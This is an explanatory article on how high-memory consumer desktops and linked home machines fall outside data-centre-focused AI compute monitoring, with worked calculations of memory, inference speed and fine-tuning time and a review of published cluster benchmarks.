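# High-memory consumer computers, pooled home devices and the limits of compute monitoring

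## What compute monitoring watches, and which machines it leaves out

Compute monitoring is any scheme by which an authority learns who holds or uses large amounts of AI computing power, or "compute". The idea appeals to governments and researchers because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and chips are easier to count than software or ideas. So far the schemes have concentrated on data centres. Two other sources of compute do not look like data centres, either from the street or in a company's accounts. A private buyer can order a desktop computer with enough memory to run some of the largest models that developers publish for download, and free software can join several such machines, or many ordinary ones, into a single system.

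### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A large language model consists mainly of its parameters, the billions of numbers (more than a trillion in the largest models) that determine what it writes. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. Other developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model, usually by the token.

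Training starts from random parameters. The computer predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this process briefly on a small set of examples to change how a finished model behaves. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. Running a model, called inference, does not change its parameters.

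These jobs differ enormously in size. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers: total FLOP measures a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. A common yardstick for speed is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware, use an estimate of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-4. They put the H100's peak at 990 trillion FLOP per second and assume that a real run achieves 30 percent of it. One chip would then need

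2×10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 9.9×10¹⁴) ≈ 6.7×10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,100 years. To finish in 100 days a developer needs nearly 7,800 chips. They cannot work alone, either. In ordinary training the chips must combine their corrections to the parameters after every step, so developers put them in one place and join them with very fast links. The numbers have also kept growing. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

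Fine-tuning can take very little compute by comparison. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with $200 and one graphics chip.

Inference falls in between and has two phases. In the first, prefill, the computer processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and must read parameters from memory again for each token. Its speed then depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from memory. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces both the memory a model needs and the amount of data read for each token. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter, with some loss of quality. Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, a design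 in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but each token requires far less reading. A computer with a lot of moderately fast memory suits such models well, which is the main reason desktop machines have become relevant to compute monitoring.

### The premises of compute monitoring

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties of AI chips, by which they mean high-end chips for data centres.

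The chips are detectable, at least in bulk, because a training cluster holds tens of thousands of them and draws dozens of megawatts. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would need more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and storage. The buildings cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits. An operator could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it.

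Chips are also excludable. A parameter file is easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object with a finite capacity, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut them off. Chips are quantifiable too, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, few firms make them. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market in data-centre graphics chips.

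Most proposals for monitoring draw on several of these properties. A registry would record who owns each AI chip. Reporting rules would require developers and cloud companies to declare large training runs. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require a seller or cloud provider to establish who a customer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. An on-chip mechanism, built into the chip or its firmware, would report, prove or restrict how or where the chip is used.

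### Why its proponents left small computers out

The first guardrail that Sastry and colleagues recommend is excluding consumer-scale computing. People now use computers for their economic, political and private lives, so monitoring all computation would expose almost everything about them. It would also burden an industry that grew quickly partly because nobody needed permission to compute, and it would concentrate power in whoever did the monitoring.

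They weigh those costs against the claim that AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a scheme limited to them would leave nearly everybody alone. They also say that renting enough cloud capacity for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, larger than any publicly known run at the time, would cost at least $100 million. Their calculation is actually for a run of GPT-4's size. At the same rental rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $520 million, which strengthens their point that no hobbyist will attempt such a run.

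The argument is good for frontier training, but the same authors are much less confident about inference. Running a single copy of a model takes relatively little compute, which makes it "extremely difficult" to detect the computers doing it, and once someone publishes or steals the parameters, copies can spread anywhere. They also compare AI chips with uranium, but the comparison fails here because a weapon design is of little use without enriched material, while a published model lets a person with moderate skill skip the expensive training step.

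How much this matters depends on whether the danger lies in relative or absolute capability. If the worst risks come from whichever models are the most capable at a given moment, a few large developers will hold those models, and monitoring can find those developers. If the risks begin at some fixed level of ability, that level gets cheaper to reach every year, and models on unmonitored hardware will eventually reach it. Sastry and colleagues accept the second possibility. They expect many capabilities, including risky ones, to become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute, and they advise using governable compute to prepare defences in the meantime. They therefore excluded small computers deliberately, knowing the risk. But they did so before today's desktop machines were available, and guessed that a single copy of a large model would need "perhaps only a few dozen chips".

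### High-memory desktop machines

A gaming PC has two separate stores of memory, one for the processor and a smaller, faster one on the graphics card. A large model does not fit on the card. In a machine with unified memory, the processor and graphics unit share one pool, so a model can use nearly all of it. Apple markets its version as "high-bandwidth unified memory", but this is a different product from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked onto data-centre chips, which is faster. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and reads it at 3,350 GB per second.

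On 25 August, Apple (2026) announced the largest current example, a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip and up to 512 GB of memory, which it advertises for running "frontier-class" open-weight models. Apple claims up to 4.3 times the peak AI performance of the previous chip, but that figure refers to arithmetic, which mostly affects prefill. Memory bandwidth, which governs decode, rose by 50 percent. The 512 GB version went on sale in late October at $22,299 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*).

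Nvidia's DGX Spark is a much smaller box with 128 GB of memory. Its list price rose from $3,999 to $4,699 in February, according to NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). AMD, the third chip designer, sells mainly to other manufacturers. Its newest chip of this type supports 192 GB, and TechRadar lists machines built on it by Acemagic, GMKtec and Framework. Framework opened pre-orders for its version on 30 September, with prices starting at $6,469, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *锐龙AI Max+ PRO 495版Framework Desktop预售，6,469美元起* (2026). TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026) lists another PC with the same chip and memory at $7,399.

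| Machine | Unified memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 480 W | $22,299 |
| Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 480 W | $10,799 |
| Framework Desktop (AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495) | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | — | from $6,469 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W (power supply) | $4,699 |

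These prices work out to about $34 to $44 per gigabyte, and they have been rising. Apple stopped selling the previous 512 GB Mac Studio in March because of a worldwide memory shortage, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026). TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that the upgrade to 512 GB now costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that no new memory plant will reach volume production before late 2027, and that the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary is one of the three big memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Memory has become more expensive in 2026, whereas Sastry and colleagues assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper and that monitoring would weaken as it did. Price currently limits who owns these machines, though a small business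 or a determined individual could still afford $22,299.

Some people already use them for serious work. Viticci (2026), in *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS*, describes running a group of AI agents on a borrowed previous-generation 512 GB Mac Studio. The agents use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, and continuously sort the notes for a long software review. He writes that any consumer can "in theory" buy the new Mac Studio off the shelf.

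### Pools of ordinary devices

The other kind of hardware is a pool of individually unremarkable devices that share the work of one model. Some pools sit on a single desk. Apple supports linking Mac Studios by cable to combine their memory, and claims that four together run a model up to three times as fast as one. Its prices encourage this. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model* that a buyer can get the same total memory, and a second computer, for less money. Other pools connect machines over the internet, and their owners may never have met.

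The two main ways to split a model across machines are pipeline parallelism and tensor parallelism. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a run of consecutive layers, the stages a token passes through in turn, so the machines send each other only intermediate results. Tensor parallelism divides the work inside each layer, so all the machines can work on the same token at once, but they must exchange results constantly. In both cases, the links between machines are the bottleneck. The M5 Ultra reads its own memory at 1,200 GB per second, while one of its Thunderbolt 5 ports carries at most 120 gigabits (15 GB) per second, which is 80 times slower. A fast home broadband line is at least a hundred times slower than that port.

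Slow links hurt training most, because the machines have to combine their corrections at every step. Low-communication training tries to avoid this by having machines work separately for many steps and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to training on many linked gaming chips, but called massively decentralised training "currently technically infeasible". Several groups have since trained language models over the internet, so the claim of infeasibility no longer holds as written.

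### Which premises survive in a home

High-memory consumer computers are not detectable from satellite images or electricity bills. Apple's *Mac Studio* specification page describes a box 19.7 cm square that weighs 3.6 kg and draws at most 480 watts, far less than an electric kettle. Amazon's cluster drew about 50,000 times as much. The sale is easier to trace, because Apple builds the 512 GB version to order and so has a payment and a delivery address. But that record is out of date as soon as the owner resells or moves the machine.

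Consumer computers are excludable only at the point of sale, where a seller can refuse a customer. Once the machine is at home, its holder is normally also its user, and no cloud company can cut off access.

These machines are easier to quantify than one might expect, since manufacturers publish their memory and bandwidth. Speed is harder to compare. Apple's page gives no figure for operations per second. Nvidia advertises one petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) for the DGX Spark, but Notebookcheck notes that this figure applies to 4-bit numbers and relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. It is not comparable with the 990 trillion FLOP per second that Sastry and colleagues use for the H100, which applies to 16-bit numbers without the shortcut. A regulator could measure speed with a standard test, but counting the machines in use would be harder.

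The premise about supply holds upstream. Apple, Nvidia and AMD design the chips in the table, and three companies dominate the supply of memory. But the same type of memory also goes into phones and laptops, so a memory maker cannot tell from an order what the finished product will run. Supply also spreads out quickly downstream. TechRadar counted at least 37 different mini PCs that used AMD's previous chip of this kind. A rule could still bind the three chip designers, but it would have to distinguish a machine for running large models from one for editing film, and Apple sells the same Mac Studio for both.

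### Three kinds of blind spot

People who call home computing a blind spot for AI governance can mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ too.

A blind spot of *coverage* is hardware that no rule applies to. Consumer machines fall mostly into this category, because export controls and reporting thresholds were aimed at data centres. A legislature can close such a gap by changing a definition.

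A blind spot of *detection* is hardware that a rule covers but the authority cannot find. Smuggled data-centre chips are the familiar example. If a government required owners to register every computer with more than 256 GB of unified memory, an unregistered Mac Studio in a spare room would move from the first category into this one, but the authority still would not know about it.

A blind spot of *use* is activity that leaves no record with any provider. When somebody queries a model on a company's servers, the company has an account, a bill and usually a log, and it can refuse the request or report it. Renting a cloud server to run an open-weight model leaves a smaller record, perhaps the customer's name and the hours of chip time. Viticci's agents leave no record with anyone. Apple advertises this as a benefit, promising "complete privacy" and no need to count tokens, and it is one for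 nearly all buyers. Registering the machines would not remove this blind spot, because an authority could know the owner, address and serial number of every machine and still not know what any of them had been asked to do.

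## What the arithmetic says can fit, run and be trained

Published specifications are enough to calculate whether a model fits on a computer and how fast, at most, the computer could run or train it.

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October, is a good example because it is aimed partly at people with desktop machines. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Its context window, the text, images and sound it can take into account at once, is a million tokens. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it is the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two M5 Ultra Mac Studios.

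### Memory

The parameters take up

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter, or M = P × b.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) each it needs about 1.63 TB. At exactly 4 bits each it would need 408 GB. The 4-bit version actually takes about 493 GB, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), which describes running the model with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software.

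The extra 85 GB probably has two causes. The model's 4-bit format, Nvidia's NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scaling factor with every block of 16 parameters, which raises the average to 4.5 bits. Developers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at 16 bits. In a mixture of experts, most parameters belong to the experts, small sub-networks from which the model picks a few for each token. Owen (2026), in *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers*, relays technical details from Hugging Face, a site that hosts the download, including that the experts hold about 97 percent of the parameters. If the experts take 4.5 bits per parameter and everything else takes 16, the total is

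(0.97 × 816 billion × 4.5/8) + (0.03 × 816 billion × 2) ≈ 494 GB,

which is almost exactly Apple's figure. This layout is an inference from the file size, but it makes a large difference to the speed estimates below.

A running model also needs a key-value cache, a record of its work on earlier tokens that saves it from processing the whole text again for each new one. The cache grows with the context, so the full formula is

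memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache per token × tokens of context, or M = P × b + c × T.

Hugging Face calculates that Muse Spark Open needs about 250 KB of cache per token. That comes to 2 GB for a context of 8,192 tokens, 17 GB for 65,536 and 266 GB for the full million tokens. With the longest context, the 4-bit model needs about 760 GB, which fits in two 512 GB machines. One machine would have only 19 GB left after loading the parameters, and the operating system and intermediate results also need memory. Apple concludes that the model does not fit on one machine.

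Apple's memory figures for two smaller models agree with the formula. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits, should need 54 GB before any cache and used up to 68 GB with a context of 65,536 tokens. Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters at 8 bits, should need 128 GB and used up to 158 GB.

Owen advises most developers to rent access to Muse Spark Open, partly because Hugging Face demonstrates it only on data-centre hardware, with 32 Nvidia H200 chips for the 16-bit version and a single server for the 4-bit one. Renting makes sense for most people, since two 512 GB Mac Studios cost $44,598. But the model can run on much less hardware than the H200 set-up, and someone who particularly wants to keep the work off other people's servers could buy the two Macs.

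### Decode: how fast the model can write

Decode needs the whole cache for each token as well as the active parameters, as Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The limit is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token, or R ≤ B ÷ (A × b + c × T),

where A is the number of active parameters. On average Muse Spark Open takes 493 ÷ 816 ≈ 0.6 bytes per parameter, so its 42 billion active parameters come to about 25 GB. With a short context, the cache adds little. An M5 Ultra reads 1,200 GB per second, which gives

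1,200 ÷ 25.4 ≈ 47 tokens per second.

The model does not fit on one machine, so this ceiling applies to two or more machines using pipeline parallelism. The machines run their layers in turn, so only one reads memory for a given token at a time. Adding machines to the pipeline makes room for a larger model but does not increase the speed for a single user. In tensor parallelism, all the machines read at once, so their bandwidths add up. Four machines have a ceiling of 4 × 1,200 ÷ 25.4, or about 190 tokens per second.

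Both ceilings are probably about twice too high. The 0.6-byte average treats all parameters alike, but the model uses its 16-bit parts far more often than its experts. Each layer has 256 experts and uses only 8 of them per token, so the active experts account for about 25 billion parameters. The other 17 billion active parameters would then be stored at 16 bits, and the amount read per token becomes

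(25 billion × 4.5/8) + (17 billion × 2) ≈ 48 GB.

That lowers the ceilings to about 25 tokens per second for the pipeline and 99 for four machines splitting every layer. Apple measured just over 36 tokens per second on four machines, which is below both four-machine ceilings.

Long contexts slow the model further. At 65,536 tokens, the cache adds 17 GB to each read, and the pipeline's ceiling falls to 18–29 tokens per second, depending on which estimate of the parameters is right. Two Mac Studios have enough memory for a full million tokens, the longest context Meta advertises, but at that length the ceiling is about 4 tokens per second on either estimate.

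The formula also affects which machines to buy. Four 256 GB Mac Studios cost less than two 512 GB ones and have twice the combined bandwidth. If the buyer can make tensor parallelism work, the four machines have a higher maximum speed, but they need more cables and lose more time to communication between them.

### Prefill and the speed of the M5 Ultra

Arithmetic is the bottleneck in prefill because the machine reads each parameter once and uses it for many prompt tokens. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so

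prefill time ≥ 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ arithmetic speed, or t ≥ 2 × A × T ÷ F.

Apple publishes no value of F for the M5 Ultra, but it can be estimated in two ways. Zakharko (2025), in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, tested an iPhone 17, whose chip was among the first with Apple's new circuits for multiplying matrices. Its five graphics cores reached about 7.4 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 1,000 operations per core in each clock cycle. From this, Zakharko estimated that the 40-core M5 Max would reach 70 trillion FLOP per second. The M5 Ultra joins two M5 Max chips (Apple, 2026), so it should reach about 140 trillion.

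The other estimate starts from the previous chip, the M3 Ultra. Willison quotes a figure of 26 trillion for it from EXO Labs, which develops software for linking machines. When Apple announced the M5 Ultra, it said the chip has up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's peak AI compute. In its Mac Studio announcement, it said up to 4.3 times. Those multiples give 112 to 117 trillion for the M5 Ultra, within about 25 percent of the first estimate. This section uses 140 trillion, the figure more favourable to the Mac. The H100's figure is 990 trillion, so an M5 Ultra is about 0.14 of an H100-equivalent, or 0.11 on the lowest estimate.

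At that speed, a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes Muse Spark Open at least

2 × 42 billion × 8,192 ÷ 140 trillion ≈ 5 seconds

on one machine's arithmetic. A prompt of 65,536 tokens takes at least 39 seconds, and a million tokens more than ten minutes. The M3 Ultra would need three and a half minutes for the 65,536-token prompt. The formula is optimistic for long prompts because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The user does not pay the full cost every time, though. A coding agent that keeps its cache between steps only has to process whatever text is new.

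This helps explain why some machines are better at prefill and others at decode. Nvidia's DGX Spark performs about 100 trillion FLOP per second by EXO's figures, almost four times as many as the M3 Ultra, but has a third of the M3 Ultra's memory bandwidth. EXO therefore connected the two, ran prefill on the Spark and sent the cache to the Mac for decode. Tom's Hardware found the same difference between the Spark's chip and Apple's smaller M4 Max.

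### Why mixtures of experts suit these machines

Consumer machines with unified memory have much more memory for their arithmetic speed than data-centre chips do.

| Chip | Memory | Arithmetic speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 990 | 1 | 0.08 GB |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 512 GB | about 140 | 0.14 | 3.7 GB |
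| Apple M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 26 | 0.03 | 20 GB |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 100 | 0.10 | 1.3 GB |

The M5 Ultra has about 45 times as much memory per unit of arithmetic as the H100. Much of that memory is little use for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, because the machine takes too long to read it. If Muse Spark Open were dense and still took up 493 GB, a pipeline of Mac Studios could generate at most 2.4 tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. Its maximum speed is ten to twenty times as high because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

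| Model | Parameters in memory | Read per token | Ceiling at 1,200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion, dense, 16-bit) | 54 GB | 54 GB | 22 tokens/s |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion, dense, 8-bit) | 128 GB | 128 GB | 9 tokens/s |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion, 42 billion active, 4-bit) | 493 GB | 25–48 GB | 25–47 tokens/s |

Muse Spark Open has thirty times as many parameters as Qwen, but its speed ceiling is slightly higher even on the cautious estimate. Part of the difference comes from quantization, since Qwen would also run faster at 4 bits. Most of Muse Spark Open's speed advantage over a dense model of the same size comes from skipping 248 of the 256 experts in each layer.

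Slow arithmetic hardly matters during decode. Writing 47 tokens per second takes about 4 trillion FLOP per second, or 3 percent of the M5 Ultra's estimated peak. An H100 serving one user would leave an even larger share of its capacity idle, so data centres batch many users' requests and read each parameter once for the whole batch. A home user who runs several agents at once can do the same on a smaller scale, so the ceilings above apply to a single stream of text, not to a machine's total output. Batching helps less with a mixture of experts, because different tokens need different experts and the machine has to read more of them.

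Under a rule that counts H100-equivalents, two 512 GB Mac Studios count as 0.28 of one, but they can hold the 4-bit parameters of Muse Spark Open, which would take seven H100s. H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure of training capacity, but they badly understate the size of model a machine can run. An authority that cared about running models would also need to look at memory and bandwidth.

### Fine-tuning at home

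Training needs more memory than inference because the machine has to keep track of how it is changing each parameter. In the usual recipe for full fine-tuning, each parameter takes 2 bytes, its latest correction another 2, a more precise copy of it 4, and two running averages that smooth the corrections 8. The total is

memory ≈ 16 × number of parameters, or M ≈ 16 × P,

before intermediate results. A 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen 3.8 needs 432 GB, which just fits in a 512 GB Mac Studio. Muse Spark Open needs about 13 TB, or 26 of those machines, at a cost of roughly $580,000.

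LoRA avoids most of this. The machine can store the frozen original parameters at 4 bits, and only the added ones need the full 16 bytes each:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + 16 × added parameters, or M ≈ P × b + 16 × p.

If the added parameters amount to half a percent of the model, the total for the 27-billion-parameter model is about 17 GB, less than the memory on some gaming cards. The total for Muse Spark Open is about 560 GB, which again fits in two Mac Studios with room for intermediate results. High-memory machines therefore matter mainly for adapting the largest models, since people could already adapt small ones on ordinary hardware.

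The time it takes depends on arithmetic. Training uses about 6 operations per active parameter per token: 2 to make the prediction, as in prefill, and 4 to work out the corrections. If D is the number of training tokens and u the fraction of peak speed that the machine achieves in practice, then

training time ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens ÷ (fraction of peak × peak speed), or t ≈ 6 × A × D ÷ (u × F).

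Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand novels, takes 6 × 27 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP. If a Mac Studio reaches 30 percent of its peak, the share assumed earlier for H100s, it runs at 42 trillion FLOP per second and finishes in about four and a half days. LoRA would shorten this to about three days, because the machine does not have to compute corrections for the frozen parameters. Many fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and 10 million tokens would take less than half a day. Even at the machine's maximum power of 480 watts, the four-and-a-half-day run would use about 50 kWh, less than two days' electricity for an average American home.

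Muse Spark Open has only 42 billion active parameters, so by the same formula, tuning it on 100 million tokens would take one machine about a week of computation. Two machines sharing the work perfectly would need half that. This estimate is more speculative than the one for the smaller model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces support for fine-tuning the model in TorchTitan, a tool built for large-scale training, while the desktop tests that Meta describes ran it as an agent to write code and edit video. On paper, two Mac Studios have enough memory and computing power, but somebody would still need software that tunes a model of this size efficiently across Macs.

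Meta gave the open version extra safety training because, as PyTorch explains, it has to withstand misuse without the safeguards of a hosted service. Fine-tuning can weaken such training, as the Llama 2 Chat case showed, and could do so with far fewer than 100 million tokens.

### Training from scratch

Training a large model from the beginning is completely different. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-4, one Mac Studio would need

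10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 1.4×10¹⁴) ≈ 2.4×10¹¹ seconds,

or about 7,500 years. Finishing in 100 days would take some 27,600 machines, which would cost more than $600 million at list price, against about 3,900 H100s. It would also require the Macs to exchange corrections as efficiently as chips in a data centre, which they could not do over ordinary connections. In a full year, one machine could manage about 1.3×10²¹ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, a small model by current standards.

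The case for monitoring large training runs still holds despite these desktops, at least when people use them one or a few at a time. Creating a model also takes far more compute than adapting one. The 10²⁵ FLOP run uses about 600,000 times as much as the 27-billion-parameter fine-tune.

### Losses that the formulas leave out

Real machines fall short of these limits, and the specifications do not reveal by how much.

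Some of the loss comes from software. Zakharko measured peak speed by multiplying the same small matrices repeatedly, so the data stayed in fast memory next to the processor. In real use the data has to come from main memory, and Zakharko calculates that each graphics core would need about 93 GB per second to stay fully busy. The 80 cores of an M5 Ultra would need roughly 7,500 GB per second, six times what its memory supplies, so software must reuse each piece of data several times before fetching the next. Speed also depends on the number format, because the matrix circuits Zakharko tested accelerate 16-bit and 8-bit numbers but not 4-bit ones. If the M5 Ultra has the same limitation, it must expand 4-bit parameters before using them, and quantization speeds up decode but not prefill.

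Communication between machines reduces speed further, especially in tensor parallelism. If a model has 60 layers and its machines must exchange results twice per layer, each token requires 120 exchanges. If each exchange takes 50 millionths of a second, together they add 6 milliseconds to the roughly 10 milliseconds that four Mac Studios need to read their shares of Muse Spark Open. This lowers the ceiling from 99 to about 62 tokens per second. Most of the added time is spent waiting for each exchange to begin and end, so the amount of data hardly matters. Apple tries to shorten the wait with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one Mac read another's memory without involving the other's processor. Over the internet, where a single exchange can take 20 milliseconds, the same scheme would need more than two seconds per token.

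Quantization is harder to assess, because it can reduce a model's quality, and the loss can't be calculated from the number of bytes. According to Owen, Hugging Face describes the loss of accuracy in the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open as negligible. This is plausible for a version released alongside the original, but a user may want to quantize the model further. At an average of 3.5 bits per parameter, it would shrink to about 357 GB and fit on a single $22,299 Mac Studio, with plenty of space for its cache. Users would have to test the model to find out whether it still writes good code at that size.

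## Bench tests of linked desktop machines

In October, Apple linked four M5 Ultra Mac Studios and ran Muse Spark Open on them at just over 36 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but 37 percent of the cautious calculation's ceiling of 99 tokens per second. Other testers have linked Apple's previous generation of machines and run models with up to a trillion parameters, also at speeds well below the calculated ceilings.

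### Apple's test of Muse Spark Open

Apple tested the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open with a context of 8,192 tokens. The exact speed was 36.73 tokens per second, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), a Korean report on the test. Four 256 GB machines have enough memory for this and cost $43,196 in total. Apple's sample command for a smaller model requests 128 tokens for a single user. If the Muse Spark Open test used the same settings, it would have measured about three and a half seconds of text generation.

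Meta advertises the model for two machines, not four. Fernandez (2026) points out in *Muse Spark Open* that Meta had not published a speed for two by late October. Apple tested two machines as well as four, and KMUG reports that going from two to four greatly improved both the writing speed and the wait for the first token.

Apple also compared the M5 Ultra with the older M3 Ultra on two models that fit on one machine, Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Medium 3.5. The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast and later tokens 1.6 times as fast. The first-token gain is close to the 4.3 to 4.5 times increase in arithmetic speed that Apple advertises, and the gain on later tokens is slightly larger than the increase in bandwidth would suggest. The M5 Ultra's power draw peaked at about 300 watts, compared with 200 for the M3 Ultra. Four M5 Ultra machines would therefore draw about 1,200 watts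 at peak, less than many hairdryers.

Four machines reached only 37 percent of their ceiling. At 36.73 tokens per second, each token takes about 27 milliseconds, while reading the parameters at full bandwidth should take only 10 milliseconds.

Chips rarely read memory at their advertised speed, which explains part of the difference. In the test that Willison described, EXO Labs ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on an M3 Ultra, which generated 32 tokens in 0.85 seconds. That is 38 tokens per second, or 74 percent of what its bandwidth allows. The DGX Spark reached 65 percent. If the M5 Ultras also reach 74 percent, reading takes about 14 milliseconds.

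Communication accounts for about 6 milliseconds of the rest per token, by the earlier estimate, which leaves 7 or 8 milliseconds. Some of this is probably coordination inside each Mac, because the graphics unit does the computing, the main processor handles communication, and the two have to synchronise before every exchange. Dividing each layer four ways also gives each chip smaller jobs, which tend to use its circuits less efficiently.

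Based on the same breakdown, a rough estimate for the two machines that Meta advertises is 25 tokens per second with tensor parallelism, or 18 with a pipeline. Either speed would be comfortable for a conversation but slow for an agent that writes a lot of code.

### Splitting a model between machines on a desk

In a two-machine pipeline, the first Mac sends the second only one small message per token, so even a slow cable is enough. However, each Mac is idle while the other works on a token.

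Prefill can avoid much of this waiting. The software cuts the prompt into pieces, and while the second Mac processes the first piece, the first Mac starts on the next. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, points out that this can make prefill substantially faster on two machines. It doesn't speed up decode, because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

Tensor parallelism keeps all the Macs busy at once, but it requires more than a hundred small exchanges per token. Latency, the fixed delay before data starts to arrive, therefore matters more than the cable's capacity.

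Until late 2025, that delay was the main obstacle on Macs. Data sent over a Thunderbolt cable passed through the processor and the operating system's networking software at both ends. In December, Apple's macOS 26.2 added RDMA over Thunderbolt 5, which skips most of those steps. The delay fell from 300 millionths of a second to under 50, according to *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025). For Muse Spark Open, whose 62 layers need 124 exchanges per token, that would cut the waiting per token from 37 milliseconds to about 6.

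The improvement can be larger in practice. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, went from 5 to 25 tokens per second on four Macs. That saves 160 milliseconds per token, far more than Geerling's latencies would predict, so the old connection must have caused other delays.

antirez bet that tensor parallelism would not be "viable at all" at the speed of the links between two Macs or two DGX Sparks. The tests on Macs have gone against him. Likhomanenko (2026), in *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a talk at Apple's developer conference in June, ran the dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 on one M3 Ultra and on four. The four wrote nearly three times as fast.

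Mixture-of-experts models speed up less than dense models when machines are linked. Geerling got 32 tokens per second from Qwen3 235B on four machines, while the best result on one machine was 20.4, according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*. That is a 1.6-fold gain, although the two results came from different software. A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer parameters for each token than a dense model of the same size, so there is less reading time to divide among the machines, and the fixed communication time makes up a larger share of the total. The models that best suit a single high-memory machine therefore gain least from adding more, unless they need the extra memory to run at all.

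### Cables, ports and set-up

The machines also have to be close together and directly connected. Geerling found no Thunderbolt 5 switch, a central box that would let each Mac use a single cable. For the lowest latency, every Mac needs a cable to every other Mac, an arrangement called a mesh. A mesh of four Macs takes six cables and uses three ports on each. Geerling's Macs had five suitable ports each, so a mesh could in principle connect six machines with 15 cables, but in late 2025 he had seen only clusters of four.

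A ring needs fewer cables because each machine connects only to its two neighbours. But messages to other machines have to pass through the ones in between, which adds latency. Likhomanenko explains that on a four-machine mesh, Apple's communication software can send small messages directly and large ones around the ring.

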